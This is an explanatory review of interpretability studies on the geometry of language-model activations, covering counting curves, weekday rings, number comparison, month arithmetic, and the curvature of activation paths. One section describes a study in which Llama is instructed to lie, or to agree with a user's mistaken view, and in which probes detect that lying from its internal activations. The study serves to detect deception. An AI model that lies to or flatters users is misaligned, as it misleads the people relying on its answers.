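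Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If both were straight axes, 8 remaining characters and a 4-character word would be at (8, 4), and a 9-character word would be at (8, 9). The diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal, separates words that fit from words that do not. A flat boundary fitted to centroids in three dimensions predicted line breaks in real text with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evidence for this last step comes mostly from decoding. The intervention shows that the remaining space affects the decision, but not that the later layers use this boundary. Gurnee and colleagues also think words of several tokens must require something more.

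Several attention heads together produce the curve of counts. In layer 0, each important head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Since tokens average about four characters, a head that attends to the line break for four tokens would contribute an estimate of about 16 characters during that time and a larger one afterward. It then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Each head's output lies roughly along one direction, and adding these outputs together produces the curve. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

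The researchers also used their account to construct "visual illusions". In listings of changes to computer code, some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which can mark a new starting point for the count. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line length, the heads also attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. Of 180 two-character strings they then tested, most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, but a few, mainly from code, disrupted the prediction badly. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

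These illusions are useful evidence because they change only the text, whereas editing the activations directly could push them to values they would not normally reach. They support the claim about which tokens the heads attend to more than the claim that the model uses the curve. The evidence for the curve comes from the two interventions and the head weights, which together show a specific operation that needs more than one dimension. Some steps remain unexplained, including how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

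Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has a related mechanism. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked the model to write sentences of a given length ending in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". They found three attention heads in layer 18 whose combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches. The same heads are active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, where the model has to infer the length.

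In one test, the prompt contained two random strings of 30 to 50 characters. The researchers replaced the activations at the ends of these strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters, and the model predicted that a third string would end at about the shorter length. The keys for target lengths and the queries for current positions also lie on similar curves, and they match best where position equals length, as in Claude. Because the intervention replaced whole activations, it shows that the model uses the stored length, but the evidence for the curve's role comes only from the plots and cosines.

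### Steering along a curve

In May 2026, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested curves by moving activations along them, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and people's ages. They averaged the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same answer, then fitted a smooth curve through these averages.

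The researchers fitted a second curve to the outputs. When the answer is Wednesday, the model gives most of the probability to Wednesday and much of the rest to Tuesday and Thursday, so the average outputs for the seven days also form a loop. To compare two outputs, they took the square root of each probability and measured the straight-line distance between the results.

The first two numeric columns give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The last two show how far the outputs moved off that curve during steering, so lower is better.

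| Task | Correlation, measured along the curve | Correlation, measured in a straight line | Straying, steering along the curve | Straying, steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are less surprising than they look, because both distances add up steps through the same centroids in the same order. If the steps are fairly even in each space, the two distances will correlate whatever the shapes of the curves.

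Steering is a better test. For each pair of answers, the researchers replaced the activation with 50 successive points between their centroids. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated token became more probable than any day. This is plausible because, on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 radii from the centre and 0.8 radii from the nearest day.

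Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path through the outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found followed the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. The search covered only 32 of the principal components they had used to fit the curve, which limited the activations it could find.

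The method also works in two dimensions. When a prompt listed words in the order of a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, the activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one of the sheet's two coordinates changed the row of the predicted word but left the column almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse.

These experiments show that position on the curve at layer 28 controls the output. They provide less evidence about how the model reaches its answer, because the activation already represents the answer at that layer and only a few layers remain. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly, and they leave changing the intermediate steps of a calculation to future work.

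### A continuous ring or seven states?

A smooth curve through the seven weekday centroids contains points between the days only because the fitting procedure puts them there. In October 2026, *Spokes, not a Ring* tested whether the model uses these points. The researchers took sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", moved the weekday's activation around the fitted ring at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the effect at the end of the sentence. Equal steps around the ring had very unequal effects. The output hardly changed near each day's centroid but changed quickly between the days.

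They also measured sensitivity, or how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at a late layer. In Llama, a small movement along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect between two days as it did at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral-7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. When they combined all directions of movement, the ratios fell to 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01 respectively. On a map of the plane in Llama, the regions of low sensitivity extend outwards through the seven days like the spokes of a wheel.

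Earlier studies found that ordinary activations tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, which suggests that the spaces between the spokes are unusual places for an activation. The researchers caution that nobody yet knows how reliable this sign is. The pattern depends partly on the day names in the output vocabulary, since excluding them weakened it but did not remove it.

The time of day barely moves activations around the ring of days. In sentences that combined each day with 22 clock hours, the hour shifted activations in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", shifted activations about as much as the hour did. 99.8% of the variation with the hour lay outside the plane of the ring.

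An intervention confirmed that the model represents the time of day outside the ring of weekdays. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along the difference between "late" and "early", after removing the part along the ring, made the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

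The gaps between days also stay empty when the day is uncertain. As sentences became less definite, from "Always on Monday, never on Tuesday" to "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations moved along the line from one day to the centre rather than across to the other day. They were 21 to 27% closer to the centre for evenly split sentences than for definite ones.

Across 32,799 excerpts of natural web text ending in the name of a day, the activations for a single day were scattered by 0.65 ring radii, not much less than the distance of 0.90 radii between neighbouring days. Most of this scatter arose because context shifted the activations for all seven days together. To remove this shared shift, the researchers put each of the seven names at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the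 days formed separate clusters with few activations between them.

The choice of layer explains much of the conflict with manifold steering. *Spokes, not a Ring* repeated its test on the arithmetic questions from Wurgaft and colleagues. Moving the weekday's activation at layer 2 produced the staircase again, while moving the last token's activation at layer 28 produced a smooth change. After an early change, many layers can still push an in-between activation towards one day or the other, whereas the model converts an activation changed at a late layer almost directly into probabilities.

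The two interventions also act on different tokens. One changes the day named in the question, and the other changes the day about to appear in the answer. Changing the question's day gave the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22, while changing the answer's day had no effect before layer 18. A point between Tuesday and Wednesday makes sense as an answer, because the model can divide its probability between the two days, but it may have no meaning as the day in a question.

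Smooth steering near the output is therefore weak evidence that a concept is continuous throughout the model. The weekday results may not apply to every curve, though, since there are only seven days. Colours, which vary continuously, were left for later work.

### Comparing numbers along straight lines

Numbers also lie on a curve in many models. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, September 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mostly doesn't use this curve to compare two numbers, though the curve looks like it might be useful for that task. The prompts had the form "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", with two-digit numbers.

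The activations for the first number form a curve in a PCA plot at layer 13. But patching along a single direction was enough to change which number the model chose. At layer 14, one attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where it lies along a new direction, *v*₁. The second number is already there, along a direction *v*₂ that is nearly at right angles to *v*₁. Their sum is a point in a plane, where a straight line separates the pairs whose first number is larger from the rest. Patching this plane had about as much effect as patching the entire activation at that layer.

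Twelve neurons do most of the comparing. Six in layer 14 respond only when the two numbers fall within certain ranges, and some compare the numbers within a limited range. Six in layer 15 combine these local results into an overall answer, which the model stores along one direction. Patching the plane had much less effect when the researchers held the twelve neurons at their original values.

The model stores the position of the larger number and looks up the number itself later. When the researchers copied activations from the prompt with 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10, the model output 3, because the copied activations specified "the first number" rather than "60".

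Line breaking is also a comparison, but Claude uses a curve for it while Qwen compares numbers using straight lines, probably because different parts of the network make the comparison. In Claude, an attention head has to give its highest score at a particular difference between two quantities, and a dot product cannot do that if each quantity has only one dimension. In Qwen, attention only brings the numbers together, and neurons compare them. Two straight directions are enough for this because neurons can respond above or below a threshold.

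The result shows that a curve can be present while simpler directions inside it carry a computation. Hindupur and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient, since the model might have other ways to reach the same answer. They found some of the directions with distributed alignment search, which can pick up shortcuts, although the matching heads and neurons make that less likely here. They also tested only numbers at least 10 apart with different first digits, and the curve might matter more for telling apart closer numbers such as 42 and 43.

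### Adding months in base ten

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and then converting 14 to February. It does not start at August on the circle of months and turn halfway around, as one might guess.

The first step was to find where the model combines the two inputs, using distributed alignment search. Just before the MLP of layer 18, at the last token, changing either the month or the number of months in the activations made the model give the expected new answer more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, changing either input no longer worked well, but changing the result did. The position and layer were the same for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition.

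Probes found a circle at every depth at the token that names the month or day. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

Patching between tasks gave more direct evidence. When the researchers copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, perhaps because the month questions never require it to represent hundreds. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. The model could not have distinguished them if it had computed only a position on a 12-month circle.

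The experiment also showed where some of the model's mistakes occur. Llama often fails when the sum is large, as in "twenty months after October". For month questions that it had answered wrongly, patching into an addition problem still produced the correct sum, such as 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

The addition itself does involve circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers. On a circle with period *T*, the sum *n* has an angle of 360° × *n*/*T*, and Llama uses periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The sum 14 is at 0 degrees on the circle with period 2, because it is even, and at 144 degrees on the circle with period 10. The sum 24 has the same two angles, but the two sums differ on the circle with period 20, where 14 is at 252 degrees and 24 is at 72 degrees.

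Feucht and colleagues found these circles by training probes on plain addition, then used the same probes to change the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold to do this, which suggests that these features alone may not fully control the answer.

In the layer-18 MLP, 28 neurons (about 0.2%) do most of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each period. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the plane of its circle, scaled by how strongly it fires, and the vectors in a group add up to a vector that points at the correct angle. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, some of the probability moved to neighbouring answers.

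This is consistent with the finding that moving a weekday's activation around its circle in an early layer changes the answer. The circle at the name of the day or month encodes which one it is, and the model then converts that into a number. The second circle, at the last token, appears after the addition is complete. Manifold steering at layer 28, ten layers after the addition, therefore acts on its result. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

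### Training only the geometry

If the decimal circles help the model add months, making them more regular might make it more accurate. Todd, Haklay and colleagues tried this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (November 2026), using a harder set of month questions with sums of up to 96. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered every question with a sum of at most 12, but only 36.3% of the full set.

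The researchers added a low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable weights, and left the original weights unchanged. They rewarded the adapter for bringing certain layer-18 activations closer to ideal positions on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and did not train it on the model's answers. One set of circles represented the starting month and another represented the number of months to add. They trained only on questions with sums up to 24.

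The geometric method raised accuracy on the full set to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for an adapter trained in the usual way on the correct answers. That adapter also made the decimal circles more regular, although its training did not target them. The geometric method still needed supervision, because the researchers had to supply the two numbers that determine each answer. But its results show that a description of a model's internal geometry can be accurate enough to guide training.

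A further test suggests that the better circles did not cause the better answers. For each question, the researchers copied the improved positions on the circles into the original model and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, no more than when they copied a random subspace of the same size. They recovered most of the improvement when they instead copied the 16 directions in which the trained and original activations differed most.

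Todd and colleagues found the same pattern for line breaking. Llama-3.1-8B represents character counts on a helix at layer 5, similar to the curve in Claude, and removing the three-dimensional subspace containing the helix made line breaks much less accurate. The table shows the average distance in characters between the predicted break and the correct one.

| Version of the model | Average error |
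|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 |
| Trained on the correct line breaks | 4.6 |
| Trained only to make the helix more regular | 7.3 |
| Original, with the improved helix patched in | 12.9 |

The original model therefore depends on the subspace that contains the helix, but making the helix more regular does little to improve its predictions. These results can differ because removing a subspace tests whether the model depends on the information there, while patching in a cleaner shape tests whether noise in that shape was causing the errors.

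The adapter changes weights early in the network, so training it to move the chosen activations can also change activations along other directions that later layers may depend on. The probes may also have found directions along which the numbers are easy to decode, while later layers use somewhat different directions. Either possibility would explain why training on the geometry worked but copying it did not.

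## What path do activations take through the layers and along a text?

The circles and curves in the last two sections join activations from many separate prompts. The activations in a single run also form paths, which *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls "horizontal" if they go along the text and "vertical" if they go across the layers. Researchers have mostly studied how sharply these paths bend, and some have proposed that the bends show how predictable a text is or how much computation a prompt requires.

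### Measuring a bend

Curvature in these studies is the angle between one step and the next. Suppose a path in the plane visits (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2). Its steps are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The cosine of the angle between the first two steps is 2/(2 × √2) = 0.71, so the angle is 45 degrees. The last two steps have a dot product of 0, so the angle between them is 90 degrees. The average curvature is 67.5 degrees. A straight path has a curvature of 0 degrees, and a path that reverses direction at every step has a curvature of 180 degrees.

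In a high-dimensional random walk, successive steps are unrelated and the curvature is about 90 degrees. When the points themselves are unrelated, the curvature is larger, about 120 degrees. For example, let *a*, *b* and *c* be three vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. The steps are *b* − *a* and *c* − *b*, each of length √2. Their dot product is −1 because the second step subtracts the *b* that the first step added. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore −0.5, and the angle is 120 degrees.

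### Straighter paths in the middle layers

The idea that straight paths make prediction easier comes from research on vision. The pixels of a film change in complicated ways from frame to frame, and a brain that represented these changes as a straighter path could predict the next state by continuing in the same direction. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) applied this idea to language models in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*. They proposed that the layers gradually straighten the path along a text, which makes the next activation easier to extrapolate.

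They measured the curvature of the paths of 8,408 English sentences in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. Average curvature fell by roughly 10 degrees between the first layer and the middle layers, then rose again near the output for some sentences. It did not fall this way in an untrained copy of the model. The fall was larger in larger GPT-2 models and in models trained on more text, up to about 100 million words. Sentences made of more predictable words had slightly straighter paths in the middle layers. When GPT-2 XL continued a sentence from its first three tokens, its continuation also had a straighter path than the human one. But the model always chose the most probable token, which tends to produce bland and repetitive text, so the straighter path may be due more to the kind of text than to how the model predicts.

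Even at layer 20, where paths are straighter, the sentence averages that Hosseini and Fedorenko plotted for the angles between successive steps were above 100 degrees, so a typical step still goes partly backwards. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) describes paths of this kind as "zig-zag". Predicting the next activation by continuing in the same direction is less accurate on such a path than guessing that the activation will stay where it is. If all steps are equally long and the angle is 107 degrees, the first guess misses by 1.6 step lengths and the second by 1. With equal steps, continuing in the same direction is the better guess only when the angle is below 60 degrees.

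A fall of this size doesn't require the path to keep any direction. Suppose neighbouring activations become somewhat similar because they share context, with a correlation of 0.4 between neighbours and 0.16 between activations two tokens apart. The cosine between successive steps is then −0.3 instead of −0.5, and the angle falls from 120 to 107 degrees. Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledged a similar alternative, in which predicting language benefits from context that changes slowly. *The human language processing system straightens natural speech* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that responses to speech follow straighter paths in higher areas of the human brain than in lower ones, which fits either explanation. The study's method relies on a connection between the timescale of individual responses and the curvature of the overall path.

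*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) fitted a straight line to GPT-2's layer 6 activations for three successive words, extended it by one step and measured the distance from that point to the next word's activation. If GPT-2 predicted words by extrapolating in this way, it should assign lower probabilities to words whose activations landed farther from the extrapolated point. Across about 10,000 words of stories, the correlation between distance and improbability was only 0.044. The distance did help to predict how long people took to read each word, though much less than improbability did. The path may therefore contain information relevant to human reading even if the model doesn't extrapolate it.

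### Bending the path on purpose

*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) relates curvature to entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, entropy was higher after stretches of text where the activation path bent more sharply. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in entropy. An intervention could test whether curvature affects predictions.

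They then moved single activations in the middle layers by a fifth of the distance to the next token's activation. They drew the direction from the whole space, from a random plane, from the plane in which activations vary most, or from directions in which the path had been moving. Entropy rose and fell reliably with curvature only when the moves followed the path's directions. The effect was largest for moves in the plane of the path's last two steps.

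This shows that those directions matter, but it can't isolate the effect of the bend. Adding some of the previous step to the current activation straightens the path, but it also changes the activation's content. The previous step is the difference between the activations of the two preceding tokens, so the current activation gains some of what distinguished the later token and loses some of what distinguished the earlier one. Later layers could respond to this change in content without being sensitive to the angle.

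King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature in layers 7 and 8. These models had slightly lower entropy than ordinary ones, and models rewarded for curvature had higher entropy on two of three datasets. Prediction error on held-out text was about the same across all the models. Straightening therefore made the models slightly more confident but no better at prediction, although one would expect better prediction if models relied on straight paths to predict.

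### Straightening as a model learns from its context

If straight paths help prediction, a path should also straighten as a model picks up a pattern from its context. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-27B, which has 46 layers. They defined straightening as the curvature at the first layer minus the curvature at a later one.

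In 600 story passages, each with a last word that is predictable only from the whole passage, straightening began in the early layers, peaked in layers 15 to 25 and declined towards the output. It was much weaker when the tokens of each passage were shuffled. Shuffling kept the same tokens, so the difference must come from their order.

The next test used the in-context word grids described earlier, enlarged to 6 × 6. The researchers inserted a five-word test walk, valid on the grid, into each list of words. Neither this walk nor any four-word part of it had appeared in the context. Early in the list, the model gave similar scores to neighbours and non-neighbours of the current word. After hundreds of words, it gave neighbours clearly higher scores, and the activations followed a straighter path along the test walk in layers 15 to 25. Showing the model the same test walk once beforehand made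 almost no difference to either result, so copying cannot explain them.

Hosseini and colleagues compared five context lengths, from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Straightening correlated with the model's preference for neighbours (*r* = 0.87), and more closely with the neighbours' scores alone (*r* = 0.99). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each comes from only five points and the two quantities being correlated both rise with context length. With so few points, the correlation of 0.87 falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

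A harder version used a hidden 4 × 4 grid. Each position had four related words, and the walk produced one of them at random whenever it reached that position. Certain pairs of words never appeared next to each other in the context but did in the test walk. The model still gave valid words a higher probability than invalid ones, and the path was again straighter than with a short context. The model must therefore have learned more than a list of word pairs.

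Yet extrapolation cannot help predict these walks, because away from the edges a random walk on a grid is equally likely to continue, turn left, turn right or go back. If the activations copied the grid perfectly, the average angle between successive steps would be 90 degrees, which makes a straighter path than the 120 degrees expected for unrelated points. The path may therefore straighten simply because the activations of words that are neighbours on the grid move closer together as the model learns it.

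### Better answers without straighter paths

The link between straightening and learning did not hold when Hosseini and colleagues tested question-and-answer tasks. In few-shot tasks, the model sees several solved examples and must continue the pattern. An example might give "Latvia" as the question and "Riga" as the answer, always with the same line break and label "A:" between them. The researchers measured each part separately, using eight examples followed by a test question and keeping only the cases the model answered correctly. They also compared riddles with and without eight solved examples before them.

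| Task | Part of the text | Change with more examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | Question | Less straight after the first example, then stable |
| Capitals of countries | Fixed label before the answer | Steadily straighter |
| Capitals of countries | Answer | No significant change |
| Riddles | Question | No significant change |
| Riddles | List of five options | Straighter |
| Riddles | Answer | Less straight |

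The path through the label gets straighter because the label repeats, and the model can predict it without knowing any capitals, but the path through the part that requires this knowledge doesn't. In other tasks, such as choosing the last of five words, the path through the answers became straighter or more curved with no consistent pattern. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models have several ways of using context, only some of which straighten the path.

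This makes curvature a poor sign of ability. A straight path may reflect a repeated template, and a model can give the right answer without a straight path. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) also reports that paths briefly straighten at the ends of sentences, so two texts may differ in average curvature partly because one has shorter sentences. Curvature could still be useful for comparing the same text at different layers or after different contexts. But the few-shot experiments followed correct answers as the number of examples grew and did not compare them with wrong ones. The study that included those experiments used one family of models and no interventions.

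### Bundles of paths through the layers

If successive layers added unrelated vectors, a path across layers would bend by about 90 degrees at each step, like a random walk. Real paths have much in common with one another.

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and followed the last token of each piece through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. The paths formed a tight bundle around a common average. At each layer, the researchers could recover most of the model's output probabilities from only the 256 directions of greatest variation, out of 1,024. These directions turn gradually from layer to layer, so the researchers couldn't use the same 256 throughout.

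They approximated the movement of the whole bundle from layer *t* to a later layer with a simple formula. It expresses the activation in the bundle's main directions at layer *t*, stretches each coordinate by the amount the bundle stretches, and rotates the result to the main directions at the later layer. The remaining errors look like random noise centred on zero. Their variance grows by a factor of about e^0.18 per layer, so their typical size increases about eightfold from the first layer to the last.

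The formula describes the bundle well, but not the path of any particular text. A transformer's layers contain no randomness, so the "noise" is the part of the layers' computation for one text that the average movement leaves out. It presumably includes much of what makes one prediction differ from another. The shape of the bundle depends little on meaning. Random strings of tokens formed a second bundle close to the first, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. In an untrained model, the paths across layers were nearly straight and parallel, so training bends them, even though it straightens paths along the text.

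### Does curvature measure complexity?

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (June 2026), Pandey, Singh and Mahdid proposed that the curvature of a path across layers indicates how complex a computation is. They suggested that curvature might one day be used to flag difficult inputs without training probes. They measured it in radians (1 radian is about 57 degrees) in three small models, using five kinds of prompt.

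| Kind of prompt | Example | GPT-2 small | TinyLlama-1.1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | "a small cat" | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Single nouns | "eagle" | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Ambiguous words in context | "I walked along the river bank" | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Analogies | "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to" | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Reasoning | "All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins" | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

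The paper's abstract reports 0.71 to 0.83 for reasoning and analogy together, against 0.27 to 0.31 for rewordings, but its detailed results put analogies clearly lower. The kinds of prompt rank in the same order in all three models. In untrained models, the differences between them shrank to less than 0.05, so the differences depend on something the models learned.

Thirty prompts of each kind are enough to detect differences this large, but the prompts vary in too many ways to identify what causes those differences. The reasoning prompts are one or more full sentences, while the rewordings are phrases of a few words. A fair comparison would include sentences that match the reasoning prompts in length and vocabulary but require no inference. The single nouns are also a problem for the proposal, because "eagle" requires no more reasoning than "a small cat", yet the gap between nouns and rewordings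 is nearly as large as the gap between reasoning prompts and nouns. The comparison also doesn't separate prompts that the models completed correctly from those they got wrong, so a high value might come from a model failing at the task.

The way the researchers built the paths may have added to the differences. For prompts of several tokens, they averaged the activations of all tokens at each layer. If these models have massive activations at the first token, as many do, that token would affect the average far more for a three-token phrase than for a fifteen-token sentence.

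Activation vectors also get longer with depth, and this growth can change the curvature even when the layers' updates otherwise stay the same. Suppose each layer adds an unrelated vector of length 1 and a vector of length 2 in a fixed direction shared by all layers. The cosine between successive steps is then 4/5, which gives a curvature of 0.64 radians. Increasing only the shared vector's length to 3 raises the cosine to 9/10 and lowers the curvature to 0.45. The reported curvatures are all far below 1.57 radians, the value for unrelated steps, so successive steps must point in similar directions. Measuring the angles again after subtracting each layer's average activation would show how much of that similarity remains.

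Pandey and colleagues did not change any activations, and they acknowledge that their results are only correlations in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In the caption of their plot for ambiguous words, they also call the values "mock data". That plot concerns a different result, but the caption is a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the curvature figures. The evidence so far shows that different kinds of prompt can produce different angles, but it doesn't show that an angle measures complexity.

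### Directions that turn from layer to layer

Another approach is to track how the difference between two groups of activations changes from layer to layer. In *Representations in Motion* (October 2026), Yang, Chan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and instructed it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they drew a line at every layer from the centroid of the activations for false statements to the centroid for true ones.

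In the early-to-middle layers, the two lines were nearly parallel, so the model separated true from false in the same way whether or not it was about to lie. From about layer 9 they turned apart, passing through a right angle and ending up nearly opposite. The same happened when the model had to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when it had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view. It did not happen when the model answered wrongly from lack of knowledge, since those answers had no stable direction to compare.

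The result in the final layers is expected, because a model that is lying answers "False" to a true statement, so its activation has to lead to the opposite word by the end. The gradual turn is more interesting, but two fixed directions would be enough to produce it. Suppose one represents whether the statement is true and the other, at right angles to it, represents the answer the model will give. If their strengths are *p* and *q*, the honest line is (*p*, *q*) and the lying line is (*p*, −*q*), and the cosine between them is (*p*² − *q*²)/(*p*² + *q*²). As *q* grows and *p* shrinks, the cosine falls smoothly from 1 to −1.

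Yang and colleagues also copied the average outputs of selected attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. Copying a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in the model's answers, and copying more heads turned the lines further. Copying random heads had almost no effect on the answers or the turning. The researchers conclude that the turning and the lying have a common cause, but do not claim that the turning produces the lie.

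They then described each individual run by its positions along three directions at every layer. From these positions, a simple classifier could tell whether the model had answered honestly, lied as instructed, or failed to lie when told to, with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy was 77% on instructions with unfamiliar wording. A classifier trained on these explicit instructions was 68% accurate when the model played roles such as a salesperson with a reason to mislead. The paths therefore contain information about what the model is doing, some of which carries over to new situations. But because the classifier received the positions, its accuracy doesn't show that the bends between them add any information.

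## Does written-out reasoning follow a recognisable path?

A language model often answers a hard question better if it first writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. The activations of these tokens at a given layer, taken in order, form a path that can be thousands of points long. Several studies from 2026 examine whether such paths pass through recognisable stages and whether paths to correct and wrong answers differ. Comparing the two is difficult because wrong attempts tend to be longer and to come from harder questions.

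### A region for each step

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Base learned only to predict text, Instruct also learned to follow instructions, and R1-Distill learned from chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning-trained model. Most experiments used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The researchers prompted the models to begin each step with a label ("Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on) and to put a marker such as "####" before the final answer.

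The researchers recorded the activations of the token just before each step label and the token just before the answer marker. The activation before "Step 3" comes after the model has written two steps but before it writes that label. For each step number, they trained a linear probe to distinguish the activations recorded before that step's label from all the others.

In the Base and Instruct models, the probes for steps 1 to 5 all came close to perfect accuracy at some depth. Early steps were easy to identify at almost every layer. For step 5, accuracy was only 0.58 to 0.77 at layer 0, depending on the model, and passed 0.90 only after layer 6. In R1-Distill, the probes for steps 3 to 5 were less accurate but still reached 0.90. When probes trained on one version were tested on another, their best-layer accuracy was above 0.90 for nearly all pairs. The directions that encode the step number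 are therefore present before any training in reasoning and are largely unchanged by it.

Sun and colleagues found one difference between the models. At layer 0, the probe for the answer marker was more than 99% accurate in R1-Distill, compared with 93% in Base and 80% in Instruct. They conclude that reasoning training makes activations reach, at an earlier layer, a region associated with finishing. But activations at layer 0 mainly represent the token itself, so the probe may be more accurate in R1-Distill because that model writes the same token before most answer markers. Similarly, the probe for Step 1 was more than 99% accurate at every layer, probably because the token before "Step 1" is normally the end of the fixed prompt.

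### Progress in the reasoning or position in the text?

The step regions could reflect how much of the problem the model has solved, how many steps it has written, or just how much text there is so far. All three increase together in an ordinary solution.

When Sun and colleagues shuffled the step labels before training, the probes' average accuracy fell to 0.59, so their accuracy on the real labels did not come just from fitting arbitrary labels. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to progress, step count and text position all at once, so the drop does not show which of them matters.

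In another control, the researchers removed the formatting instructions from the prompt. The Instruct model still wrote "Step" labels in 64.5% of its answers. The rest were paragraphs, separate lines, numbered lists or a single block of text, and the researchers divided them at natural boundaries such as paragraph breaks. The original probes, without retraining, identified the segments in these unlabelled answers with a best-layer accuracy of at least 0.84. The regions therefore don't depend on the word "Step". They might still depend on position, since the third paragraph of an answer always comes after the second.

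A probe with an accuracy of 0.84 can also be wrong about nearly half of the activations it assigns to step 3. Solutions average 4.5 steps and have one answer marker each, so fewer than one activation in five comes just before step 3. The estimate of nearly half assumes that the probe is right 84% of the time both for these activations and for the others.

The transfer between models fits a simple count of steps better than it fits Sun and colleagues' interpretation that the regions track progress in reasoning. The three models write solutions of different lengths, with a median of six steps for Base, five for R1-Distill and four for Instruct. A model about to write step 3 of 4 is much closer to finishing than one about to write step 3 of 6, so if the activations encoded the fraction completed, a probe for "step 3" should transfer poorly between them. A more decisive test would split the same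 reasoning into more steps, or add steps that contribute nothing to the solution.

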